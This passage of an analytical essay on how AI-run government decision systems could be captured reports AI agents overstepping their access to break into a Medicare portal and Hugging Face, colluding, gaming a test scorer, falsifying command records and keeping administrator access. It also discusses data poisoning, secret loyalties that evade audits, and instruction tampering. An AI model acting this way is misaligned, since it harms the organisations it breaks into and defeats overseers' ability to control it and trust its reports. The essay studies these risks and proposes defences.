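So the scheme depends on outsiders who can see the decisions and have a reason to challenge them. It suits grants for open-source software, because the applications are public and disappointed rivals will read the winning ones closely. Housing benefit is a poor fit, because Leila's neighbours aren't allowed to read her file, and if the model pays a claim it should have refused, no particular person is harmed and likely to complain. Someone wrongly refused can appeal, which can start the check. Juries would also have to examine exactly what the model received, because a printout would not show white text on a white page.

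Buterin's warning is more convincing than his remedy, at least for benefits. The remedy is worth trying for procurement, research funding and other spending where the files are public.

### AI agents as intruders

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government website, although nobody had asked it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and got past the portal's restrictions on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia).

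OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file, all without an account or password. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or had kept its access. The headline of iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts the company's finding on credentials, which matter because they could have let an intruder come back. The portal was an old standalone system for aggregate figures, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

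The delay in discovering and reporting the intrusion is more worrying than the damage it caused. Stone (2026) calculates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to notify the government. OpenAI sent its warning on 10 September to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff first looked at it nearly 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion during this time, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why. Stone also points out that the AI company holds nearly all the evidence an affected organisation needs. Australia therefore depends heavily on OpenAI to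 find out what happened.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was much larger. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, and OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test of their hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to exploit a flaw in a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, but some tasks were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

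Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools they describe as often unreliable for much of the reading. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. Their counts are therefore approximate, but they come from the transcripts of more than a thousand agents as well as the message board.

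According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July, found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, and were running their own commands on a Hugging Face server the next day. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They copied four private code repositories and changed the source code in one, but the change never reached a released product. If it had, Hugging Face's users might have received altered software from a supplier they trusted.

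Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, using AI tools that sift security alerts, and made the attack public on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests, so the staff had to use an open model on their own machines. A ministry that relied entirely on an outside developer's model could have the same problem during an attack.

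OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, though it had seen earlier signs. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over the software store that supplied the test environment. They shut it down and blocked the known weaknesses, but the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted it to respond earlier.

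The damage to customers was small. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that agents read five datasets connected with hacking tests and some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or packages.

The incident also indirectly indicates where a leading developer stood on RAND's scale. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. Level 3 is supposed to protect against insiders, and an environment that test agents could take over from within would probably not have met it. But OpenAI may protect its stored weights much better than its test machines, so this is weak evidence about the security of the weights.

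### From breaking in to ruling

To capture a decision system, an intruder must break in, keep access, go unnoticed and have the altered decisions obeyed. The 2026 incidents are much more relevant to some of these conditions than to others.

There is fairly strong evidence that AI agents can stay in a system once they get in. In July OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Agents running on a different model had also found a signing key that earlier agents left behind, and used it to create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Other OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months, according to independent researchers whose findings Fortune (2026) reported in September. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page.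 But staying on a neglected wiki is much easier than staying in a treasury's payment system.

How long an intruder can stay also depends on how closely the defenders are looking. If they have a 2% chance of finding it on any given day, it has about a 3% chance of lasting six months. If the daily chance is 0.2%, that rises to about 70%. The Medicare case suggests that some government systems are closer to the 0.2% rate, but it isn't conclusive, because the agent apparently came and went, and a brief visit is harder to detect than an intruder who changes decisions every day.

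The agents tried to hide some of what they did, with limited success. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false records of commands, all on a small scale. The agents falsified these records because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts. The Hugging Face attack became known in less than a week despite their efforts. The false records still give a government reason to log an agent's actions on a separate machine that the agent cannot write to.

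Neither incident tested whether people would obey an intruder's decisions, because the agents made no official ones. Automation makes obedience easier to get, because fewer officials have to go along with a forged order. But it lasts only until people discover the intruder. They can then disconnect the system, restore an old copy and pay pensions from last month's list, if they have kept one. An outsider who wants to rule for long therefore has to keep the changes small enough to escape notice, like the instruction described earlier that refuses one claim in 200. A foreign power that only wants to read files or stop payments at a critical moment doesn't need obedience.

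The agents do not appear to have been seeking power over anybody, either. In the Medicare case the agent was looking for figures, and at Hugging Face the agents were trying to pass a test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warns that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve an objective. It gives a lower-stakes example, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. An assistant that did the same with a public housing list would seriously harm somebody, even if it was not seeking power.

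The safeguards were also weaker than usual. OpenAI says the systems it uses with its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack, which is plausible, though the company is judging its own product. Criminals and hostile states would not run those safeguards either. Schneier expects that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

The incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can break into real organisations, and that hundreds can cooperate to do so without human direction, but weak evidence that an outsider, human or artificial, could control a state's decisions for long. They add to the fear of capture mainly because AI agents make the first step, breaking in, easier. An intelligence service that once needed a large team of skilled hackers for a long campaign may soon need only a few people and a great deal of computing power.

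### Limits on what an agent can do

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text or stay within its task, so the immediate defence is to restrict what it can do when it fails. Payment software can reject any payment above 2,000 euros whatever the model does, whereas a limit written in the model's standing instructions works only if the model follows it. The software that handles Leila's claim could likewise give the agent a credential that opens only her file and expires after ten minutes. A sentence planted in her tenancy agreement might then corrupt her case, but the agent could not open anyone else's.

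In the July incident, the credentials that agents found in a public dataset would have been useless if they had expired long before. OpenAI had also given many agents one shared credential for its software store, which let them leave each other messages there without exploiting any flaw. But some of these agents held the key that issues credentials, and short-lived credentials offer little protection against an intruder who has it. That key needs much stronger protection than any single credential, such as a rule that several people must approve its use.

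Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposes an "authority ladder" for US federal agencies in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. On the lowest rung, an AI reads approved information and makes suggestions, and a person remains responsible for acting. On the middle rung, an agent may take reversible actions in a confined environment, with short-lived credentials, full logs and human approval before it enters more important systems. The top rung is for agents that can change important records, run code on live systems or make decisions with legal or financial consequences. Before allowing this, an agency would need an independent security evaluation, continuous monitoring, a quick way to cancel credentials and a rehearsed response to incidents. Every system would also have an authority statement listing what it can reach and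 what it may do without approval.

The authority statement may be the most useful part, because it would force an agency to find out what its agents can do. Jason Truppi, a retired FBI cyber agent, writes in FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails* that most agencies cannot consistently reconstruct what data an AI system touched or which permissions it used. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) advised in July 2026 that organisations should also set explicit limits on autonomous planning and be able to interrupt an agent.

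The bottom rung looks too lenient. A system that only makes suggestions counts as low-risk there, yet Niu's court secretaries gained power by drafting replies that the emperor was free to reject. The UAE Cabinet's 32 AI advisors would also be on this rung. An agency could correct this leniency by also asking how many decisions depend on a system's advice and how often officials reject it.

Permissions also don't prevent bad decisions that fall within an agent's authority. An attacker can manipulate an agent that approves or refuses housing benefit into refusing Leila's claim without exceeding its permissions. A daily cap on refusals, with a person reviewing cases once refusals in any district exceed their usual number, would at least stop an attacker from using the same trick against thousands of households overnight.

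## Control of the code, the instructions and the training

A daily cap on refusals protects claimants only while nobody changes it. The cap is a line in the code around the model, and anyone who controls the update channel can rewrite it without tricking the model or stealing a caseworker's password. That person can change how the system treats everyone, and the change will look like routine maintenance.

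### From a programmer's desk to every claimant

Suppose parliament raises the savings limit for housing benefit. A programmer at the contractor writes the change in source code, the text that programmers write and read, and a colleague reviews it. A build server then translates the source code into the program that the machines run. Somebody signs the program, and the IT agency releases it.

The programmer can add something nobody asked for, and it may go unnoticed. The new savings limit may take ten lines, but the update that includes it could contain 2,000 lines of other corrections, and a condition that delays claims from certain postcodes may look like a fix to how addresses are handled. The programmer can only propose the change, however, as long as the reviewer does his job. The reviewer can approve a change he knows to be bad, but somebody else has to write it. Many organisations let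 a senior programmer approve his own work in an emergency, such as when payments fail on a Friday evening, and then one person can both write and approve a bad change.

Whoever administers the build server has more power than either the programmer or the reviewer. The administrator can make the server produce a program that differs from the source code they agreed on. The reviewer reads only the source code and won't see the difference, because the build server produces a long string of machine instructions that hardly anyone reads.

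The next step is signing the program. A digital signature is a number computed from the program and a secret key, and the ministry's servers reject any update without a valid one. The signature proves that somebody with the key signed the program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that anyone reviewed it. A person who holds the key and can upload files to the release system can therefore bypass the writer, the reviewer and the build server.

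The release manager decides which version runs, where, and from what date. Acting alone, he can hold back a correction or bring back an old version that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature. If the system allows different versions in different regions, he can also choose which version each region gets.

Adding people to the channel can make it more or less safe, depending on how many of them a bad change needs. Suppose that each of five people has a 1% chance per year of giving in to a bribe or a threat, independently of the others. If a bad change needed all five, the chance would be one in ten billion. If any one of them could make it alone, the chance would be about 4.9%, and hiring a sixth person would raise it. A real channel falls between these two cases. People near its end usually come closer to being able to make a bad change alone, because they can replace what everyone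 before them has checked.

Standing instructions often go through fewer steps than code before they take effect. They are ordinary text, and an operator may keep them on a settings page so that staff can correct the wording without waiting for a software release. A change can then take effect within minutes, without a build or a signature, and perhaps without a second person reading it. New model weights take weeks or months to train, which leaves plenty of time for review, but reviewers cannot read weights the way they read code or text.

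The app on Leila's phone contains very little of the system. It sends her claim to a central service, which handles all claims with the same program, model and instructions, so when the IT agency replaces that program, every decision in the country from then on uses the new version.

Engineers limit the damage from bad updates by giving a new version only a small share of the work at first, which protects well against accidents. If a ministry decides a million claims a year and tries the new version on 1% of them for a week, the new version handles about 190 claims. A fault that crashes half of them will be obvious on the first day, but an update that wrongly refuses one claim in 200 will produce only about one wrong refusal during the trial, which will be hard to spot because the letter looks like any other refusal.

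### Thompson's compiler

A ministry could not establish that a system is trustworthy just by obtaining its complete source code and having its own experts read every line. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He gave the lecture in 1983, and it was printed in August 1984 (Coffee, 2004, *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*). Thompson asks how far one should trust a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses, meaning hidden harmful functions, and suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the program.

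Thompson describes a bug he deliberately planted in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. *Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) reproduces the passage for other Unix users. The altered compiler recognised the source code of the Unix login program and mistranslated it, so that the finished program also accepted a password known to Thompson. Anyone who read the login program's source code would have found nothing wrong.

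Someone checking the code might still have found the trick in the compiler's source code. But a compiler is a program too, and an earlier copy of the compiler has to translate it. Thompson's version also detected its own source code and put both alterations back whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the source code. After that, an expert could read every line of the login program's and compiler's source code and find nothing wrong, but every copy of the login program built in the usual way would still let Thompson in.

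*Ken Thompson* (Daring Fireball, 2015) quotes Thompson's moral that checking source code, however closely, won't protect someone who runs code written by people he doesn't trust. Thompson adds that he could have chosen a program closer to the hardware, or the instructions built into the processor, where such a bug would be even harder to detect.

The argument is sound, but it concerns only what reading the code can prove, which is a narrower claim than people sometimes suppose. The altered compiler also has to keep recognising its targets as programmers rewrite them over the years, which is difficult. And people who build the same source code with independent tools and get different results will know that something is wrong (a build that allows this comparison is called reproducible). Coffee concludes from the lecture that important systems should be treated as untrustworthy and need independent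 limits on what they can do. A payment ceiling in the treasury's software is independent only if the people who update that software do not also update the benefits system.

### SolarWinds and xz

Hackers attacked thousands of organisations through the build step in 2020. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that customers used to monitor their computer networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's build system and made it add a hidden entrance to Orion during translation. The source code that SolarWinds' programmers reviewed was unchanged. The company signed the altered program and sent it out as an ordinary update from March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then used the entrance against about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies.

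One of SolarWinds' customers, the security firm FireEye, found the intrusion in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. FireEye's staff had noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and they eventually traced the break-in to Orion.

The attack on xz in 2024 exploited trust in a person. For years, a single volunteer had maintained xz, a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, while other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that the volunteer was too slow and should share the job. Jia Tan gained the right to publish new versions, and in February and March 2024 published two containing a backdoor, hidden code that could let an attacker into the machines running them. Part of that code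 was in the published package but not in the public source code that other programmers would normally read.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He looked for the cause, found the hidden code and announced it on 29 March. By then the new versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux, but a few months later they might have been on servers all over the world.

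Outsiders made both discoveries after noticing a side effect, an unfamiliar phone in one case and a slow login in the other, which they were able to investigate themselves. An update that only changed the outcome of some benefit decisions might have no such side effect. Freund could also examine xz because anyone can download it, whereas only a few people at the ministry and its suppliers could examine a closed government platform.

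### Horizon

The people who attacked SolarWinds and xz had to deceive a supplier or a volunteer. In the UK Post Office's Horizon system, the supplier's own staff could alter the records with the access they had for their ordinary work.

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 2000. Subpostmasters run most of these branches under contract. ICL, a company that Fujitsu later absorbed, designed and operated the system. Horizon recorded every stamp sold and every pension paid out, and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster compared these figures with what was there. If cash was missing, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster responsible. Many made up the difference from their own savings, then found a new shortfall the next time.

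The Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters for theft and false accounting. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, puts the number prosecuted at about 1,000, of whom only 50 to 60 escaped conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. About 236 people went to prison. The volume also links 13 suicides to the scandal.

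English courts at the time presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A subpostmaster had almost no way to get such evidence. She could view her own transactions in Horizon for only 42 days, later 60, and a printout for one busy day could be many metres long. Only Fujitsu's archive showed which keys somebody had pressed in the branch. The Post Office had to request these records from Fujitsu, under a contract that set charges for them, and it relied on Fujitsu to say whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Horizon's designers deliberately gave the system no button for disputing a shortfall.

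For years the Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust, and denied that anybody could change a branch's accounts from outside without the subpostmaster's knowledge. More than 500 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, Fraser (2019) found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data, install fixes that affected the accounts, and rebuild a branch's records, each without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Fujitsu's witnesses had by then accepted what a former colleague, Richard Roll, said about inserted transactions, and one confirmed that such an entry would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

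Someone with the Post Office's "Global User" rights could also insert transactions, but only while physically in the branch. The Post Office told the court it had no such ability, and Fraser held that this was wrong.

The controls on Fujitsu's staff were poor. The entire support team had a role called APPSUP for many years, although Fujitsu's internal documents said it shouldn't. The experts on both sides agreed a person with this role "could pretty much do whatever they wanted". Between 2009 and 2019 the role was used 2,175 times, or roughly once every working day. Nobody knows how often it was used before then, because Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users until 2009. Until July 2015 the logs recorded when these users logged on and off but not what they did, and even the later logs were of little use as evidence.

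Fujitsu had a written procedure for changing branch data, but it completed a fair number of the forms after the change, and in many cases the person who requested a change was also supposed to monitor it. The accountants Ernst & Young reported weaknesses in these controls in 2011, and Fujitsu was slow to correct them.

Horizon was not a case of capture, as far as anyone has established. Bugs caused shortfalls, and in his findings on remote access Fraser accused nobody at Fujitsu of altering accounts for gain. But a dishonest member of the support team could have falsified a branch's accounts to show a shortfall and left the subpostmaster to answer for it. An investigator would have had great difficulty recognising a deliberate alteration among hundreds of accidental errors. In January 2004, for example, a fix for one fault introduced another, which doubled the value of the cheques that one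 branch had declared. Fujitsu corrected it within days.

The case also shows how long an institution can defend its records, since Horizon was nineteen years old when the High Court ruled against it. According to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), a law passed in 2024 has since led to 611 convictions being quashed, and claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026. Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid anything.

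The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its full account of who knew what. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), a statement dated 8 July 2026, the inquiry's chair said he would publish the remaining five volumes together and was "some months away" from finishing them. In November 2026 the inquiry's website still offered only the first volume. The police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution by May and aimed to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

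A claimant in an automated benefits system would be worse off than the subpostmasters in that some changes to the system would leave her with no evidence of her own. The subpostmasters could count the cash in the till and knew that the figure on the screen was wrong, or at least that they hadn't stolen anything. Hundreds of them had the same experience and eventually found one another. Leila can use her payslips to prove that an administrator altered her income in the register, but she has no similar evidence if he alters how strictly the model reads "genuine hardship".

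### Grok's changed instructions

Horizon's support staff mostly changed one branch at a time, but a person who edits an AI system's standing instructions affects every case at once. This happened several times in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the effects were public because Grok answers people's questions on the social network X.

In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal its standing instructions and found that one was to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

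On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to people who had asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said publicly that somebody had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review process. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to add checks so that no employee could change them without a review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

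In July Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that feeds the chatbot, not the underlying model. It said that for 16 hours the update had given Grok outdated instructions that encouraged it to be blunt, to have no fear of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new instructions.

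The May incident comes closest to capture because, according to xAI, one person without authority steered a political answer across a whole service. xAI did not describe the July change as unauthorised, so a rule against unreviewed edits would not necessarily have stopped it. Review also depends on the reviewer's ability to predict how an instruction will affect a model, and few people reading a request to be blunt would have predicted that the model would praise Hitler.

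All three changes came to light quickly because the answers were public and the worst of them were absurd. Benefit letters are private, so if somebody added a sentence to the system's instructions that delayed claims from certain districts, each claimant would see one letter, and no single letter would look odd. Publishing the instructions would help, since journalists and opposition parties could read them, but as with published source code, readers couldn't tell whether the published text matched what the running system used.

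A person may be able to steer a model without writing anything suspicious. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, told AI models that they reported to a company's chief executive and asked for advice on investment spending. When the executive's bonus depended on raising current earnings, the models were significantly more likely to recommend cutting investment, which raises earnings now but harms the company later. The effect disappeared when the bonus depended on something irrelevant to the decision. Nobody had instructed the models to favour the executive. Their reasoning covered how the recommendation would help reach the bonus target and dismissed the long-term harm, often without treating the bonus as a conflict of interest.

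In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI said the model had reasoned from the fact that xAI built it. The company changed the model's instructions to discourage these searches.

The finding means that an auditor could search a ministry's standing instructions for forbidden commands and find none, while a harmless-looking line about who the system reports to affects thousands of decisions. So and Imas found that changes to the instructions reduced the bias, but a general disclosure of the conflict did not eliminate it. Their experiment concerned business advice, and it is an open question whether models would lean the same way when deciding benefit claims. A ministry could easily test this by running the same thousand files with and without the line and comparing the refusals.

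### Why training is harder to inspect

Standing instructions are written in words, but a model's secret loyalty to a person or group would be in its weights. These are billions of numbers, each of which plays a part in many unrelated answers, so nobody can search them for a loyalty the way a programmer can search the surrounding code for postcodes. Comparing the weights before and after an update doesn't help much either, because training can change nearly all of them a little, and nobody can translate the differences into a list of new rules.

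Training data is too large for a person to inspect by reading it. A model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, might learn from 260 billion tokens (fragments of text, each about three-quarters of an English word). A person reading 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 7,000 years to read them all. Commercial models use much more data. Forethought cites Alibaba's figure of 18 trillion tokens for its Qwen2.5 models. Software therefore has to do the reading, and someone has to tell it what to look for.

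Much of this text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for planting text there, or in any other training data, to change how a model behaves. They long assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data. That was reassuring, because the attacker would have to plant more text as the training data grew. If the share were 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of average length, to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

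Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

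The researchers tested a harmless behaviour, in which a model produced gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise wrote normally. They chose it partly because they could measure it during training. In smaller experiments they made a model switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests it should have refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

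The result is strong evidence that a larger training set alone does not protect a model, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could capture a government with 250 web pages. The attacker's pages have to get into the training data and past the developer's filters. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the switch to German, and a commercial model goes through much more training after its initial training on web text. The largest model tested was also small compared with the leading ones. Most importantly, gibberish is easy for a model to learn and easy for people to notice. If a fraudulent claimant made the ministry's model write gibberish about his claim, a human caseworker would probably take it over.

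A secret loyalty is harder to instil than a response to a fixed phrase, because the model has to recognise many situations in which it could help its beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to one politician. They describe these as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. The models favoured the politician in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring the loyalty out, and behaved like ordinary assistants in others. Teaching one of the models to respond to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000.

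Auditors who only questioned the models found nothing unless they already knew whom the models served, and even then they found little. A second AI that read samples of the training data flagged poisoned examples. This difference matters for a government that buys its model from a company, because the company usually lets customers question the model but not read its training data.

The two experiments suggest that an outsider might plant a simple trigger, but that instilling a loyalty currently requires control of a substantial part of the training. The developer's own staff, or someone who has taken over their accounts, therefore seem a more likely source of a loyalty than strangers on the web. This fits Forethought's view that the leaders of AI companies are the most likely source of secret loyalties. However, a model that favours one politician in a narrow set of conversations is far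 from the scheming AI subordinate in Forethought's scenarios, which looks for opportunities on its own.

### Passing a loyalty to the next model

Thompson's compiler inserted its alterations into every new version of itself. Forethought warns that AI models could do something similar. Developers already use models to write training data, program the training software and grade the answers of newer models. A secretly loyal model used for these tasks could pass its loyalty on to later models, and a ministry could eventually buy a secretly loyal model that no human had tampered with.

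Several parts of this sequence have experimental support, but the most important ones don't.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody trains a hidden loyalty into a model | Demonstrated in a narrow form | Lamerton and Roger, in small open models |
| Auditors who only question the model miss it | Demonstrated for those models | The same experiments, though a check of the training data flagged examples |
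| The model helps to train its successor | Ordinary practice | Developers' use of models for data, code and grading |
| A trait passes through data that never mentions it | Demonstrated for simple traits; the cause is in dispute | Research on "subliminal learning" |
| The model deliberately makes its successor loyal and conceals this | Conjecture | Forethought's argument |
| The loyalty survives several generations and reaches a government | Conjecture | Forethought's argument |

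In *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues, researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the second model sometimes became fond of cats too. If a loyalty could be passed on in the same way, a reviewer who read all the training data would see only numbers and no mention of the loyalty.

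There are two reasons to doubt that it would get far. Cloud and colleagues found the effect between models that had started from the same or closely matched weights, and a developer's next generation often starts from new weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, an inexpensive method that adapts a model by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is correct, the full training that produces a new flagship model may not transmit traits in this way. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how it adapts them for customers, so these results can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

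A model that deliberately built its loyalty into a successor wouldn't depend on this effect, since it could write ordinary poisoned examples or alter the training software. Forethought expects this to be much easier than creating the loyalty originally. Whoever first creates it has to get past the developer's other models, which might notice and object, but once loyal models do most of the development work, they would help instead. Forethought acknowledges that people who still supervise the training could catch the attempt. The training might also have to be so unusual that anyone with access to the data would see that something was wrong.

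Each new generation gives testers another chance to find the loyalty. If every generation has a 20% chance of losing the loyalty or revealing it to a tester, independently of the others, about a third of such loyalties would last undetected through five generations. Independence is again doubtful, because a developer who runs the same tests each time, perhaps with the help of the previous model, may miss the same thing five times in a row.

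A ministry that replaces its model every year therefore shouldn't assume that the new model is free of problems from earlier ones. It could ask the developer which earlier models wrote the training data, programmed the training software and graded the answers, and whether people outside the company have been able to read that data. If the developer can't answer, the ministry can't rule out an inherited back door, just as someone who has read only the source code of Thompson's login program can't rule out a back door there.

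## Control of the servers, the chips and the hosting contract

Even if a ministry could verify every line of its code and every number in its model, it would still have to run them on physical servers. Companies in another country may own those servers and the building that houses them, make the chips and control the hosting contract. The hosting company could stop every housing benefit claim by closing the ministry's account, without needing to understand how the benefit works.

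### What each holder can do

Suppose the ministry rents machines from a cloud company, which leases the building from a property firm. The model's developer keeps the weights and answers the ministry's requests over the internet. Leila's claim would then depend on these three companies, the maker of the chips, and any state whose law binds one of them.

| Holder | Reading | Changing decisions | Switching off |
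|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Little, if the ministry encrypts its disks | Hard without tampering with the machines | Cuts power, cooling or the network |
| Cloud administrator | Most of what the machines process | Can replace a program or bring back an old one | Suspends the account |
| Remote model supplier | Every file sent to the model | Can swap the model or add instructions | Stops answering |
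| Chip maker | Nothing in ordinary operation | Only through updates to the chip's own software | Withholds updates, repairs and new chips |
| State | Whatever it can order the others to hand over | Whatever it can order them to alter | Whatever it can order them to stop |

Encryption protects Leila's file if the disk is stolen, but the model has to process her payslip as readable text, and anyone who controls the machine can copy it then. Some processors now also encrypt their working memory and can sign a statement about the software they are running, but someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat these protections.

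The remote supplier can change decisions most easily, because the ministry sees only the answers. If the supplier replaced the model with a stricter one, the ministry might never know unless it regularly repeated the same test cases and compared the results. The chip maker is much further from the individual claim, but it still writes the low-level software that its chips need to work, and a malicious update to that software would operate below what the ministry's experts normally inspect.

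A state acts through the other holders, and more than one state may have power over the same machine. A data centre in Frankfurt run by an American cloud company is subject to both German and American law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, wherever they store it. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened. So a government that keeps its data at home, or sets a target for "secure government infrastructure" as the UAE has done, still has to ask whose orders the people running the machines must obey.

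### Microsoft and two of its customers

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court's staff told the Associated Press in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The agency also reported that his British bank accounts had been blocked, in an article that Nexa (2025) circulated on a mailing list.

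Microsoft denies that it cut off the court. Its president, Brad Smith, told journalists that its measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC" (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Khan's account was nevertheless disconnected, and Techzine reports that Microsoft was in contact with the court at the time to keep its services running. The company later asked a UK parliamentary committee to correct an inaccuracy in its evidence about the affair, and maintains that the court itself decided which users had access (Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*).

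The public statements don't establish who disconnected Khan, but on either account a court official lost his email after a foreign government sanctioned him. Microsoft's version may be more worrying for other institutions. If the court disconnected its own prosecutor to protect everyone else's access, American sanctions influenced its conduct without any supplier having to refuse service.

In the second case, Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military intelligence unit without a government order. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published allegations that the unit, Unit 8200, had stored a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review and found preliminary evidence that supported the reports, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians*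 (2025). On 25 September it withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from the unit, but it continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

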